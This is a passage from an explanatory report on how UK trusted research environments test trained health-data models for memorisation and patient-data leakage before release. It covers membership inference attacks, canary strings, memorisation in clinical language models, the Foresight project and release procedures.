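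Preen and Smith trained plain networks of 11 shapes on CIFAR-10 and on a table with 58,310 rows, then attacked them with LiRA. Networks with a higher stable rank were more vulnerable overall. A second measure, which combines the size of the strongest patterns in the weights with how quickly the weaker ones tail off, better predicted the true positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives. Both measures were more strongly related to attack success than the gap between training and test accuracy was, and combining them with that gap improved the predictions.

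A checker can calculate these measures from the model file, without the training data. They have no equivalent in a table, though, because they do not count people or compare their contributions. The networks also lacked dropout and normalisation layers, which are common in practice, so a cut-off that worked for them might not suit a researcher's model.

Another method uses the model's errors on individual records, which a TRE can easily obtain. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a trained image network makes large errors on some new images but on hardly any of its training images. The network would also have made large errors on some training images if it had not memorised them, and those are the images LiRA is best at detecting.

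One can estimate how many training images are vulnerable to attack by choosing an error so large that very few training images exceed it, then finding the share of new images that do. Across ten network designs and four image collections, this share was typically within 3.6 percentage points of LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives. The method needs no comparison models, and did better than the RMIA attack with two. It is similar to the loss ratio that Jebreel and Sánchez recommend, but more detailed because it uses the largest errors instead of the average.

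An error of 3.6 points is small for a network on which LiRA identifies 30 per cent of the training records, but it is too large to distinguish a network that exposes 1 per cent from one that exposes none. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, that is a difference of 100 people. Dodd and colleagues also estimate the risk for a whole model, so a checker cannot use their method to identify which patients are exposed.

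## Models that generate text or patient histories

A model that predicts readmission gives one number per patient, and an attacker has to work back from that number to the patient's record. A language model writes text, which can itself be part of a record. It predicts each token from the ones before it. Researchers build models of patient histories in the same way, using codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and lengths of time instead of words. If a hospital trained a language model on its letters, someone could type "34-year-old woman with" and might get the rest of a real patient's letter, including facts they hadn't known to ask about.

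A checker cannot review everything that a model of text or patient histories might generate. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a patient-history model with a vocabulary of 4,509 tokens. The number of possible 100-token histories has 366 digits, whereas a decision tree with 20 leaves can make at most 20 different predictions.

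Comparison models also take too long to train. This model is small for its kind, with 49.5 million parameters, yet it took four days to train. Training 64 comparison models for LiRA one after another on the same equipment would take 256 days. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes an attack that needs no comparison models and concentrates on the tokens the model predicts wrongly. According to the paper, the risk is greatest for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, such as adapting a public model to clinical letters inside a TRE, leaves stronger traces because it uses far less text and often repeats it. Membership inference often fails against models trained on huge collections of web text, because training passes over each text only a few times.

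### Counting the records that contain a string

The closest relative of a minimum count comes from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They borrowed the word "eidetic" from the term for photographic memory. A string s is k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

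Here X is the training data and each x is one example, such as a web page or a clinical letter. The smaller k is, the more serious the memorisation. A model learns to spell a common word from many examples, but a phone number that appears on only one page is 1-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it.

A TRE could turn this into a rule by refusing any model from which someone can extract a string that appears in fewer than 10 records. The TRE holds the training data, so it can count the records. But almost any 50-word passage in a set of clinical notes comes from one patient, so a rule based on the count alone would reject every model trained on notes. Unlike with a table, where counting contributors is enough, the checker also has to attack the model to find out which passages it reproduces.

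An attacker usually supplies the start of a real record and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the record. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a public benchmark of 100-token passages that each appear only once in the training data. The tester supplies the first 50 tokens and tries to recover the other 50. A TRE could run the same test with its own records, although its tester would have more help than most outsiders would.

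### What a minimum of 10 would protect

Suppose an attack on a model trained on a hospital's notes recovers the following strings, all invented:

| Recovered string | Notes containing it | Patients | Counting notes | Counting patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard phrase for a normal chest X-ray | 6,000 | 4,000 | Pass | Pass |
| A consultant's name and department | 900 | 700 | Pass | Pass |
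| "Attends the Thursday clinic for HIV" | 60 | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| "Fell on the stairs after an argument with her brother" | 40 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| A patient's street address | 3 | 1 | Fail | Fail |

The sentence about the stairs is in 40 notes, all for the woman with the metabolic disorder, because clinicians kept copying it from one note to the next. If each note is a training example, the sentence easily passes a minimum of 10. If the researcher had joined her notes into one file, the formal count would be 1, because the definition counts examples and ignores repeats within an example. The result therefore depends on how the researcher arranged the files, unless the TRE counts patients, as output checkers already do with related contributors.

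Counting notes is also misleading because repetition makes a passage easier to extract. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) cites research that often traces successful extraction to duplicated text, and other work that found a model trained on clinical notes was more likely to leak them when they were very repetitive. The passages most likely to leak would therefore pass a minimum count of notes most easily.

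Counting patients still misses some disclosures, such as class disclosure. The sentence about the Thursday clinic is based on 12 patients, but anyone who knows that a neighbour goes to that clinic can learn the neighbour's diagnosis from it.

Someone also has to choose the length of string to check. "Readmitted after nine days" might appear in the notes of 200 patients, while the full sentence about the woman's readmission appears only in hers. Adding words to a string can never make it more common, so a checker will pass almost everything if the strings are short and almost nothing if they are long.

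Common details can identify someone when they occur together. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, a report for Dementias Platform UK, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues estimate this risk for a man born in 1962 and living in one Swansea postcode district. Someone who knows his sex, year of birth, marital status and postcode district has a 6 per cent chance of identifying him in an anonymous dataset if he never married, and a 93 per cent chance if he is in a same-sex partnership.

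A researcher can apply a kind of minimum count before training by deleting rare words. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* describes a text generator whose developers left the least frequent words out of its vocabulary. They recognised that this would not be enough, because a phrase made up of common words, such as "the accident was widely reported in the press", could still identify the patient in a note. They therefore compared how the model regenerated sentences with rare combinations of words and sentences with frequent combinations.

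### Removing duplicates

Before training, software can remove repeated passages, keeping one copy of each. This would cut the sentence about the stairs from 40 copies to one. The benefit can be large, since the adapters that Tan and colleagues trained stored most of an identifier that appeared 16 times but little of one that appeared once.

Removing duplicates also changes the counts. The standard X-ray phrase found in 4,000 patients' notes would appear only once in the cleaned data, so it would look like confidential information about one person. A TRE that sets a minimum count for strings therefore has to count patients in the original notes.

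Near-copies are harder to remove. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, report that near-copies are very common in real data and that standard methods of removing duplicates leave them in place. They found that a slightly altered copy can add as much as 0.8 of an exact copy to memorisation. If each of the woman's 40 notes gave a different date in the middle of the sentence, software that looks for exact matches would keep all 40. If the effects added up at the highest rate, the 39 near-copies would count for about 31 exact ones. Shilov and colleagues also found that memorisation depends much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. A note that a doctor copies and lightly edits therefore adds more to memorisation than one that a second doctor writes afresh about the same event.

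### Planted test strings

A tester who extracts something from a model often can't tell whether the model memorised it or predicted it from other records. Planting a random string, known as a canary, in the training data avoids this problem, because the model couldn't predict the string from the other records.

Suppose a TRE adds the invented reference number 482713 to one note before training. After training, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the million possible six-digit numbers in that position. If the planted number ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it, since it would rank first by chance only one time in a million. The usual score, called exposure, is calculated by dividing the number of possibilities by the planted string's rank and taking the base-2 logarithm of the result. It is about 20 for first place and about 10 for thousandth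 place. By planting some strings once and others 40 times, the tester can also measure how much repetition affects memorisation in that training run.

Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 training patients' histories in MIMIC-IV, a widely used de-identified hospital dataset. They then tested whether a model trained on these histories could predict each patient's label from the rest of the history. Its AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 when the model's predictions for new patients were best. For patients outside the training data, the AUC was 0.500.

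The model had therefore retained a little information about individual patients. It favoured the patient's own label by more than a set margin for about 8,200 more people than expected by chance, a difference of 3.6 percentage points, but it was very confident about few of them. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the team overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, and that model recovered their labels almost perfectly.

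This is a rare check of the degrees-of-freedom rule on a generative model. The main model fails if patients are counted, because it has 49.5 million parameters and only 228,508 patients. The overfitted model also fails, assuming it has the same design, so counting patients does not distinguish weak memorisation from almost complete memorisation. Counting tokens does, because the main model had 290 million training tokens and would pass, while the overfitted model would fail with only about 1.3 million tokens from 1,000 average patients. But passing would not mean that the main model had memorised nothing.

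Planting has to happen before training, so a TRE would need to require it when approving the project. The result also applies only to the model that contains the planted strings. Stibbe and colleagues trained a separate model with labels and argue that it is a reasonable guide to the original, because the two had nearly identical errors and did about equally well on clinical predictions.

### Recalling a person or making a good inference

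Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, use tuberculosis to explain the difference between generalising and memorising. A model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record, which includes tuberculosis, was in the training data. Both predictions would be correct, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

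They tested EHRMamba2, a patient-history model trained on MIMIC-IV, by varying how much of each record they supplied. They started with the patient's age and went up to the first 50 codes, leaving out any code directly related to the sensitive condition. For each patient, the model generated many possible histories. The table shows how many patients had the sensitive diagnosis in more than 30 per cent of them:

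| Information supplied | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

With 50 codes, the model got 72 per cent of mental health predictions right, 58 per cent for substance abuse and 41 per cent for infectious disease. An outsider who knows only someone's age learns nothing from the model. One with 50 codes learns more, but a doctor could also infer more from those codes, and Tonekaboni and colleagues stress that many of these predictions are not memorisation. In one case, the codes included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which is a sensible inference. In another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls had come to the emergency department and left soon afterwards, and 31 per cent of the histories the model generated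 included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this case because they saw no clear indication of alcohol abuse in the codes, although falls are a fairly common result of drinking.

For flagged cases, they next changed only the patient's age, as the colleague did with the 34-year-old woman in the hospital example. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed much the same for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test can miss memorisation that depends on something other than age, such as an unusual sequence of codes. They also prompted the model with diagnoses that only one training patient had, together with that patient's age. Two of these prompts led the model to predict a sensitive condition, dependence on sedatives in one case and a mild manic episode in the other, but the rare diagnoses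 were themselves strong clues.

Stibbe and colleagues added a comparison with patients outside the training data. They took 300 training patients and 300 others, all with a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, they gave the model the shortest opening of the history that would single the patient out from the training data, excluding the diagnosis, and generated 20 continuations. At the model's best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4 per cent of the continuations for training patients and 16.8 per cent of those for the others, so the model was not reproducing memorised diagnoses in this test. Without the comparison, a tester might have suspected a leak, because about 12 per cent of all patients had the diagnosis. The short openings may have made the test too easy to pass, since a diagnosis can come long after the point where the continuations had to stop.

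In another test, the model had to fill in tokens 401 to 500 of 3,000 training histories and 3,000 others. It did better in both groups as the team supplied more of the preceding tokens. With 320 to 400 tokens, a gap of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points appeared in favour of the training patients, which is less than one extra correct token per patient on average. Reproducing a few dozen training patients' histories in full would give the same average, so a TRE running this test should also look at the best individual results. Those results need interpreting too, because Tonekaboni and colleagues found that the generated histories closest to real ones were short and consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

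### Language models trained on clinical notes

Tests on free text have found much stronger memorisation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned language models to make diagnoses, using the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale. They deliberately left names and dates in the records in order to measure leaks directly. They then gave the models the beginning of each training record and checked whether the output matched the rest for at least 30 tokens in a row. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3:

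| Tokens supplied | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The bottom row has the highest match rate, but an attacker would need 500 tokens of someone's notes to achieve it. The model also matched 7 per cent of the records before it was trained on them, presumably because notes are repetitive and contain standard phrases. The top row is more worrying because an attacker needs only a few lines. The original model never produced a match there, so the 2.29 per cent match rate (about 230 patients in 10,000) must come from the fine-tuning.

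Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifying details that Li and colleagues confirmed in the source records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some ages may be correct by chance or repeated from the prompt, and some names may be those of doctors, as in the paper's example. Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes and found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed, 23 of which were only the patient's sex. They found another 98 sensitive details, including histories of addiction, remarks about relatives and unusual treatments, that standard definitions of identifying information do not cover. Software that removes names and dates would leave most of these in place.

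Checking for overfitting would not have prevented this. Memorisation rose sharply from the third or fourth pass through the data, while the error on held-back records kept falling until the seventh. A researcher following normal good practice would stop at the seventh pass, when one of the models was also at its most accurate. By then, that model matched 7.5 per cent of the training records when given 100 tokens.

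Li and colleagues also found that two models with the same number of parameters reproduced very different amounts of their training data. The released version of PMC-LLaMA, a medical language model with 13 billion parameters, reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens for 18.2 per cent of the exam questions in one training set. When Li and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the model on those questions, the figure was 3.0 per cent. They suspect that the developers trained the released version for too long.

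Further training on harmless data does not reliably remove memorised text. Li and colleagues took a model that had memorised passages from clinical guidelines and fine-tuned it on exam questions. Depending on the length of the prompt, both versions reproduced between 62 and 87 per cent of the 50-token passages that either one reproduced. A model trained on patients' letters and then on public data may therefore still reproduce text from the letters.

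### Foresight

Foresight is the largest known model of this kind in a TRE. Its developers, at University College London and King's College London, trained it in NHS England's secure data environment to predict the next event in a patient's history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023.

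NHS England paused the project in mid-2025 because of concerns about GP data, not because of any finding about memorisation. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected to the use of GP data collected for research on COVID-19 and said that nobody had told it about this use.

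Little is public about privacy tests on the model. NHS England lists de-identified data, approved researchers, oversight of anything that leaves the environment, and public involvement as safeguards, but no test for memorisation. The trained model stays inside the environment. Live Forever Club's *Inside Foresight* (2025), a second-hand summary of press coverage, indicates that the team had not yet tested whether the model could reveal patient data.

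Foresight's developers published a preprint in August 2026, which the privacy campaign group medConfidential quotes at length in *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile commentary on the project. By the time of the pause, the team had trained several versions of the model and measured how well they predicted outcomes. The team had not yet asked to export even the aggregate predictions, so these had not gone through disclosure control. Foresight therefore sets no precedent for how a TRE should check a model of this size.

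Nearly everyone in England is in the data, so a useful test would measure how much the model adds to what someone already knows about a patient, rather than whether it reveals that the patient is in the data. The developers kept a separate test set, so NHS England could compare training patients with others, as Stibbe and colleagues did, and could do so without taking the model out of the secure environment.

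### Images, genomes and free text

A minimum count makes little sense for brain scans. Hotchkiss and colleagues point out that a person's brain is as distinctive as a fingerprint, so someone who got a patient's scan elsewhere could link it to one in the training data. Maps showing how activity in different brain regions is related are also unique to each person. TREs usually remove the face from a scan, but software can sometimes reconstruct it if features such as the eyes remain. Some researchers ask for the original scans because removing faces can alter their results.

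A genome is unique too, hardly changes during a person's life, and reveals something about relatives. Hotchkiss and colleagues warn that even a small part of someone's genetic data may identify them when it is included in aggregate figures. The National Institutes of Health withdrew its summary statistics because of the same risk. An attacker can combine weak evidence from thousands of genetic variants per person, and requiring at least 10 people per variant does not prevent this.

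For free text, Li and colleagues say that automatically removing identifying details is necessary but may not be enough, and suggest also considering privacy-preserving training, such as differential privacy. They also recommend removing duplicates, mainly so that models learn more than standard phrases.

Hotchkiss and colleagues ran workshops with the public, researchers and data owners. Most of the researchers did not know what risks their models posed, and the data owners felt they lacked the expertise to assess them. The team therefore recommends releasing as few models as possible and keeping the rest inside the TRE. If a model has to leave, the researcher should use privacy-preserving methods and the TRE should test the model rigorously. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) goes further and argues that only findings should leave, because nobody can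 check what patient data a very large model contains.

The data owners in the workshops considered simulated attacks adequate assurance for releasing a model. For generative models, how much assurance they provide depends heavily on which attack is used. Of the three tests that Stibbe and colleagues ran, the one with random labels gave the clearest evidence of memorisation, but a TRE cannot run it on a model that a researcher has already trained.

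## Deciding on a release request

No single check is enough to approve a model. Preen and Smith propose running the quick checks first, then running attacks only on the models that remain. Failing an early check can be enough to refuse a request, but a model that passes still goes on to the next step.

| Step | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before training | The researcher may train a model and request release later | Plan for the model to stay inside the TRE |
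| Training settings | The settings are not among the riskiest for this type of model | Retrain, or show why the settings are necessary |
| Search for stored records | The checker found no rows of data in the file | Treat the file as data |
| Structural checks | Go on to the attacks | Revise a tree or forest; attack a neural network anyway |
| Attack tests | These attacks found nothing in this model | Revise, restrict access or refuse |

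Suppose a researcher asks to release a random forest that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The data cover 1,776 patients, like one of Preen and Smith's datasets. The researcher trained the forest on 888 of them, using scikit-learn's default settings, and held back the other 888. All the results below for this forest are illustrative.

### Questions before training

A refusal wastes the least work if it comes before the researcher trains the model. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* explains that the Dundee TRE tries to find out at the start of a project what the researcher will want to take out. The researcher may have to fill in a triage form, which HIC reviews for accuracy when the release request arrives.

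The checker should ask why the model has to leave the TRE. Hotchkiss and colleagues argue that a TRE can often meet a researcher's needs without releasing the model. Others can apply to use the model inside the TRE to reproduce the results, secure links to other data environments allow further training, and clinics can send queries to a model the TRE hosts.

The checker should next consider what an attacker could learn. Jebreel and colleagues advise anyone releasing a model to check first whether the training data meet the conditions for disclosure with certainty, such as covering a whole population. If the 1,776 patients are everyone admitted to one unit in a given period, the checker should worry less about membership than about whether the model reveals a patient's other medical conditions.

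RELEASE-AI, the framework that Crespi-Boixader and colleagues published in July 2026, also starts at this stage. It has 28 statements across six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each statement has a priority (must, should or could) and a responsible role, such as the researcher or the TRE operator. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be. For example, a forest trained on routine admissions and shared with one partner hospital would rank lower on both than a public model trained on addiction clinic records.

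The TRE should also agree with the researcher which records will stay out of training. Researchers often choose a model's settings using part of the data and then retrain on all of it to get the best model. Retraining on all the data would leave the checker with no patients from outside the training data for comparison.

### Training settings

By default, scikit-learn trains a random forest of 100 trees with a minimum leaf size of one and no depth limit. It draws each tree's sample of patients with replacement, so a given patient is in the samples for about 63 of the 100 trees. Each of those trees keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome, so it predicts that patient's outcome with certainty.

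Suppose a patient died unexpectedly, and in a forest of 100 trees, the 63 trained on the patient's record predict death while the other 37 predict survival. The forest gives this patient a 63 per cent risk of death, whereas a forest trained without the record might give 5 per cent. This is memorisation, and it affects any patient whose outcome was surprising.

The default settings also meet Preen and Smith's high-risk rule for forests with more than 35 trees and more than three levels, so the checker can send the request back before running anything else. The researcher retrains with 30 trees, at most three levels and a minimum leaf size of 20. In a leaf of 20 patients, one patient's outcome usually moves the predicted risk by at most about 5 percentage points, unless the record also changes the splits. The forest's AUC on held-back patients falls from 0.83 to 0.81.

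SACRO-ML's SafeModel tools can catch risky settings while the researcher is still working. They compare the model's settings with limits in a file that only the TRE can edit, and warn the researcher about any settings likely to cause disclosure. The documentation for version 1.4.0 lists SafeModel versions of only decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, so the checker may have to review the settings by hand for XGBoost or a neural network.

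### Searching the file for stored records

A random forest does not store its training records, but the file may contain more than the forest. Intensive-care records often lack some blood results, and researchers commonly save the step that fills these gaps in the same file as the model. If that step copies values from the most similar patients, the file will contain the training records, because the step needs them. The checker should therefore list every component of the file. The researcher can fill the gaps with the median value instead.

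HIC asks researchers for the size of the model file, which is a useful clue. Thirty trees with at most 15 nodes each should take up well under a megabyte, so a 50-megabyte file would need an explanation.

*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) describes two options for models that have to store records. The researcher can anonymise the training data and remove the stored records where possible, or the TRE can let trusted users query the model without receiving the file. The guide also groups models by type of output, much as statbarns group statistics. Once the TRE and the researcher agree on a model's group, they know which checks and remedies apply.

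### Structural checks on the two forests

The checker now compares the original forest with the retrained one. If the original trees have 100 leaves each, the results are as follows:

| Check | Default settings | Safer settings |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29,800 | At most 660 |
| Degrees of freedom, with 888 training records | Fail | Pass |
| Smallest leaf | 1 patient | 20 patients |
| Minimum count by leaf | Fail | Pass |
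| Minimum count by identical prediction | Fail | Fail |
| Class disclosure by identical prediction | Fail | Fail |

A checker can't simply refuse every model that triggers a warning, as the last two rows show. Almost any forest fails the check that groups patients by identical prediction, so the retrained forest still triggers warnings even though every leaf has at least 20 patients.

The default forest fails every check, including the degrees-of-freedom check, which contributed most in Preen and Smith's experiment. These failures don't prove that the forest exposes anyone, but they justify asking for a revision without attacking it first, especially as the researcher has a safer version that predicts almost as well. The retrained forest passes the checks that are informative for a forest, but the checker should still attack it before approving its release.

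### The attack tests

Besides LiRA, version 2.0.1 of SACRO-ML includes a newer membership attack based on quantile regression. Its attacks work only on models that sort cases into categories, so a TRE would need other tools for a model that predicts length of stay in days or generates text.

The worst-case attack begins by running all 1,776 patients' records through the forest. The checker labels each set of predicted probabilities by whether the patient was in the training data, which a real attacker would not know. The checker then trains a second model, by default another random forest, on some of these labelled predictions to recognise training patients, and tests it on the rest.

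The true risk can exceed the worst-case attack's result, although Smith and colleagues describe that result as an upper bound. Suppose a model predicts 90 per cent for the 34-year-old woman with the rare disorder, and also for many elderly patients who were not in its training data. The worst-case attack uses only the predictions, so it cannot distinguish her from them. LiRA can, because 90 per cent is unusual for someone with her details, so a checker should run both attacks.

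The attribute test checks whether someone who knows most of a patient's record could use the model to fill in a missing item. For each patient, the attack removes one item, such as whether the patient has liver disease, and tries every possible value. If the model's confidence in its prediction is 92 per cent with "yes" and 70 per cent with "no", the attack guesses "yes". It makes no guess if values tie for the highest confidence or if that confidence is below a threshold set by the checker. For a continuous item such as age, the attack guesses only if the values that give the highest confidence form a single unbroken range, and the guess counts as correct only if that range lies within 10 per cent of the true value.

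The checker then divides the share of training patients whose item the attack gets right by the same share for patients outside the training data. Smith and colleagues call this the attribute risk ratio and treat a model as leaking only if the ratio is above 1. A useful model will allow some correct guesses about anyone because liver disease affects survival, so only the extra success on training patients comes from memorisation.

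| Test | No memorisation | Default settings | Safer settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA: training patients found before the eighth mistake | About 8 | 240 of 888 | 9 of 888 |
| Worst-case attack, AUC | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Liver disease guessed correctly, training patients | – | 133 (15.0%) | 53 (6.0%) |
| Liver disease guessed correctly, other patients | – | 44 (5.0%) | 51 (5.7%) |
| Attribute risk ratio | 1 | 3.0 | 1.04 |

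The TRE should refuse to release the default forest in its current form. LiRA found over a quarter of the forest's training patients with only eight mistakes, and the attack that inferred liver disease worked three times as often for training patients as for others.

The retrained forest has a ratio slightly above 1, which would count as a leak if the checker applied the rule literally. But with only about 50 correct guesses in each group, chance could produce a ratio from about 0.7 to 1.4. If the checker tests 30 items, about half of the ratios will be above 1 even if the forest has memorised nothing. A TRE therefore needs a significance test here too.

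A model with a ratio of 1 can also pose a problem. If the attack correctly guessed liver disease for 40 per cent of the patients in both groups, the ratio would be 1, but the model would still help people guess a sensitive condition. The checker would have to decide whether this is acceptable general knowledge or class disclosure.

### A failed attack is not proof of safety

An attack can miss a small number of exposed patients, so the 2025 practical guide goes too far in claiming that tools such as SACRO-ML can help to demonstrate that nobody can identify an individual's data, even partially. For the retrained forest, LiRA's result would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if it found 16 training patients before its eighth mistake. If the forest exposed eight patients completely and the attack guessed at random about everyone else, the attack would reach 16 only half the time.

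Repeated submissions make this worse. If a researcher submits three versions of a model that each expose eight patients, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. This can happen unintentionally, because researchers often retrain models with different random choices. The TRE should record every attempt and consider the failed versions when it judges the one that passes.

For small models, a checker can also run the leave-one-out comparison for every patient. Retraining a 30-tree forest 888 times, with repeats to average out chance, should be practical on an ordinary computer. The comparison would show which patients' records the forest depends on most, whereas the significance test gives one result for all patients.

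### Several models from the same data

Suppose the hospital releases a readmission model in January and an updated version in July, and the only important difference for the 34-year-old woman is that the July version was trained on her record. The January model predicts a 15 per cent risk for her, and the July model predicts 90 per cent. An attacker no longer has to train comparison models, because the hospital has released one trained without her record.

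This is differencing again, and a checker who tests only the July model may miss it. The TRE can test for it by measuring how much predictions change between the two models, both for the newly added patients and for patients in neither dataset. If the predictions change much more for the added patients, releasing both versions would expose them.

To do this, the TRE needs a record of earlier releases. The AI Risk Assessment Toolkit from VISTA, a project to introduce new disclosure tools in eastern England, includes a registry of approved models. The TRE should also keep the models themselves and a list of the records used to train each one. For models trained with differential privacy, the TRE can add up the epsilons, so two models that each have an epsilon of 1 have a combined limit of 2 for any patient in both datasets.

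### When the checker lacks the training data

Sometimes only the research team still has the exact training data, perhaps because it cleaned the records and deleted the intermediate files. The checker can then look for stored records and count parameters, but can't use the data to count the patients in each leaf or run the attribute test. SACRO-ML can still run some attacks with only the model's predicted probabilities, supplied as separate lists for training patients and other patients. The checker would have to trust that the researcher produced both lists with the model in the request.

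A TRE faces the same difficulty with a model brought in from outside. HIC may ask for evidence that the model has no embedded data, and it must have evidence that the developers used only data that HIC is allowed to host. HIC treats moving a model between two projects in the TRE as one request to take it out and another to bring it in. Without the training data or a reliable substitute, a TRE has no good basis for releasing a model and should keep it inside.

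Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023) warn in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* that a malicious researcher could also deliberately put patient data into a model. Because these checks look for accidental leaks, a TRE has to rely mainly on vetting researchers and supervising their work to prevent this.

### Hosting, licences and private training

If a model is useful but fails the attack tests, the TRE can keep the file and let approved users send queries to it. Hotchkiss and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a clinic sends a patient's details to a secure server, which prepares the data, runs the model and returns a prediction. The TRE decides who may use the service and how many queries they may send. If the clinic does not want to reveal its patients' details, homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate a prediction from encrypted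 data.

Hotchkiss and colleagues rate hosting the model on the TRE's server as low risk and write that query restrictions prevent attacks. That is too optimistic, because LiRA can work with a single prediction per person. The colleague who noticed the spike in the woman's risk needed only two queries, so a limit of 100 a day would not have stopped that. Hosting does prevent users from inspecting leaves and weights, and the TRE can round the predictions, log queries and remove users who misuse the service. It can also withdraw the model if somebody invents a better attack. However, the clinic then depends on the TRE's server for every prediction.

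Sharing a model with another university or TRE for further training is medium risk in their scheme, and public release is high risk. In federated learning, several sites train a model together without pooling their records, but they still share model updates, which attackers can also exploit.

A licence can forbid users from attacking a model or passing it on, but Hotchkiss and colleagues say it is hard to enforce across countries. The data owners in their workshops ranked six considerations in a release decision, putting attack tests first and agreements and licences last. A licence is more useful when the TRE knows every recipient and can withdraw something they value, such as access to data.

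Private training can make the file itself safer, at a cost that varies widely. Hotchkiss and colleagues trained three types of model with and without differential privacy. They measured usefulness with the F1 score, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1:

| Model | F1, ordinary | F1, private | Membership attack, ordinary | Membership attack, private |
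|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Private training made the support vector machine much harder to attack but much less useful. The random forest lost 0.10 in usefulness and remained almost as easy to attack. The attack on the neural network already had a low score, so private training reduced the network's usefulness for little visible gain, although it may protect against stronger attacks. For the intensive-care forest, limiting tree size is the better first step.

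The data owners' preferences should be treated with some caution. They ranked homomorphic encryption first of six protections and differential privacy fifth, and some declined to rank them because they did not know enough. Homomorphic encryption protects data during computation, but a model trained that way can memorise as much as any other. Of the six, only differential privacy directly limits what a released model can reveal about a single record.

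Hotchkiss and colleagues also combined the workshop rankings into a risk index, which adds up points for the data, the type of model, the protections, the release plan and any successful attacks. In their example, a decision tree scores 306, or medium risk, even though a membership inference attack on it succeeded. The score can help a committee compare projects, but it is not a probability of disclosure, and low scores on other factors should not offset a successful attack.

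### What TREs do now

The Eastern England SDE (2026), an NHS secure data environment, published a procedure for researchers that follows much the same order. Researchers use SafeModel to check for risky settings during development, then document the model's purpose and training and supply the required files. SACRO-ML tests the finished model with simulated attacks. Output checkers use the results to decide whether the model can be released, needs revision or is too risky.

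The procedure came out of VISTA, a 14-month project that cost £393,725. DARE UK's *VISTA* reports that the project "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models". This does not show how many trained models have been released, because exporting a model's outputs is different from exporting the model. An earlier DARE UK progress report describes trials of SACRO-ML with sample models.

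In Dundee, a technical expert at HIC attacks each model with full access to its parameters (white-box testing). HIC bases its decision on the worst-case results, and also reviews the project's contracts, ethics and data protection assessment. It warns that model requests involve several teams and are likely to take longer than other requests, and it reserves the right to refuse. Full access does not guarantee a thorough test, because some attacks, such as LiRA, use only a model's predictions. A checker who has the model file should therefore also examine what a recipient could read directly from it, such as the leaves of a decision tree.

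Dementias Platform UK puts more emphasis on keeping models inside the secure research environment. Its work on models involves staff from Swansea University and SAIL, the Welsh health databank. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that the platform's Data Portal now uses their risk assessment framework, and that they have developed secure hosting and federated learning. Their 2024 workshops recommended one risk assessment before a project starts and another before release, with advice from an AI expert, a clinician and at least one member of the public.

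Other NHS environments are more restrictive or less advanced. In the North East and North Cumbria, *Disclosure Control, Output Checking and Release Policy* (Ball, 2025) bars researchers from taking out trained AI models. The policy is due for review by February 2027. Reviewers there already compare each request with a database of earlier ones, including those they rejected, which would be a good basis for checking repeated model releases. The South West environment had no live projects in May 2026 and expected to develop its export procedures from pilots over the following six months, according to BNSSG ICB's *Secure Data Environment (SDE) Policies and/or Procedures* (2026). A request to release the same forest could therefore get a different answer in each region.

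### The legal test

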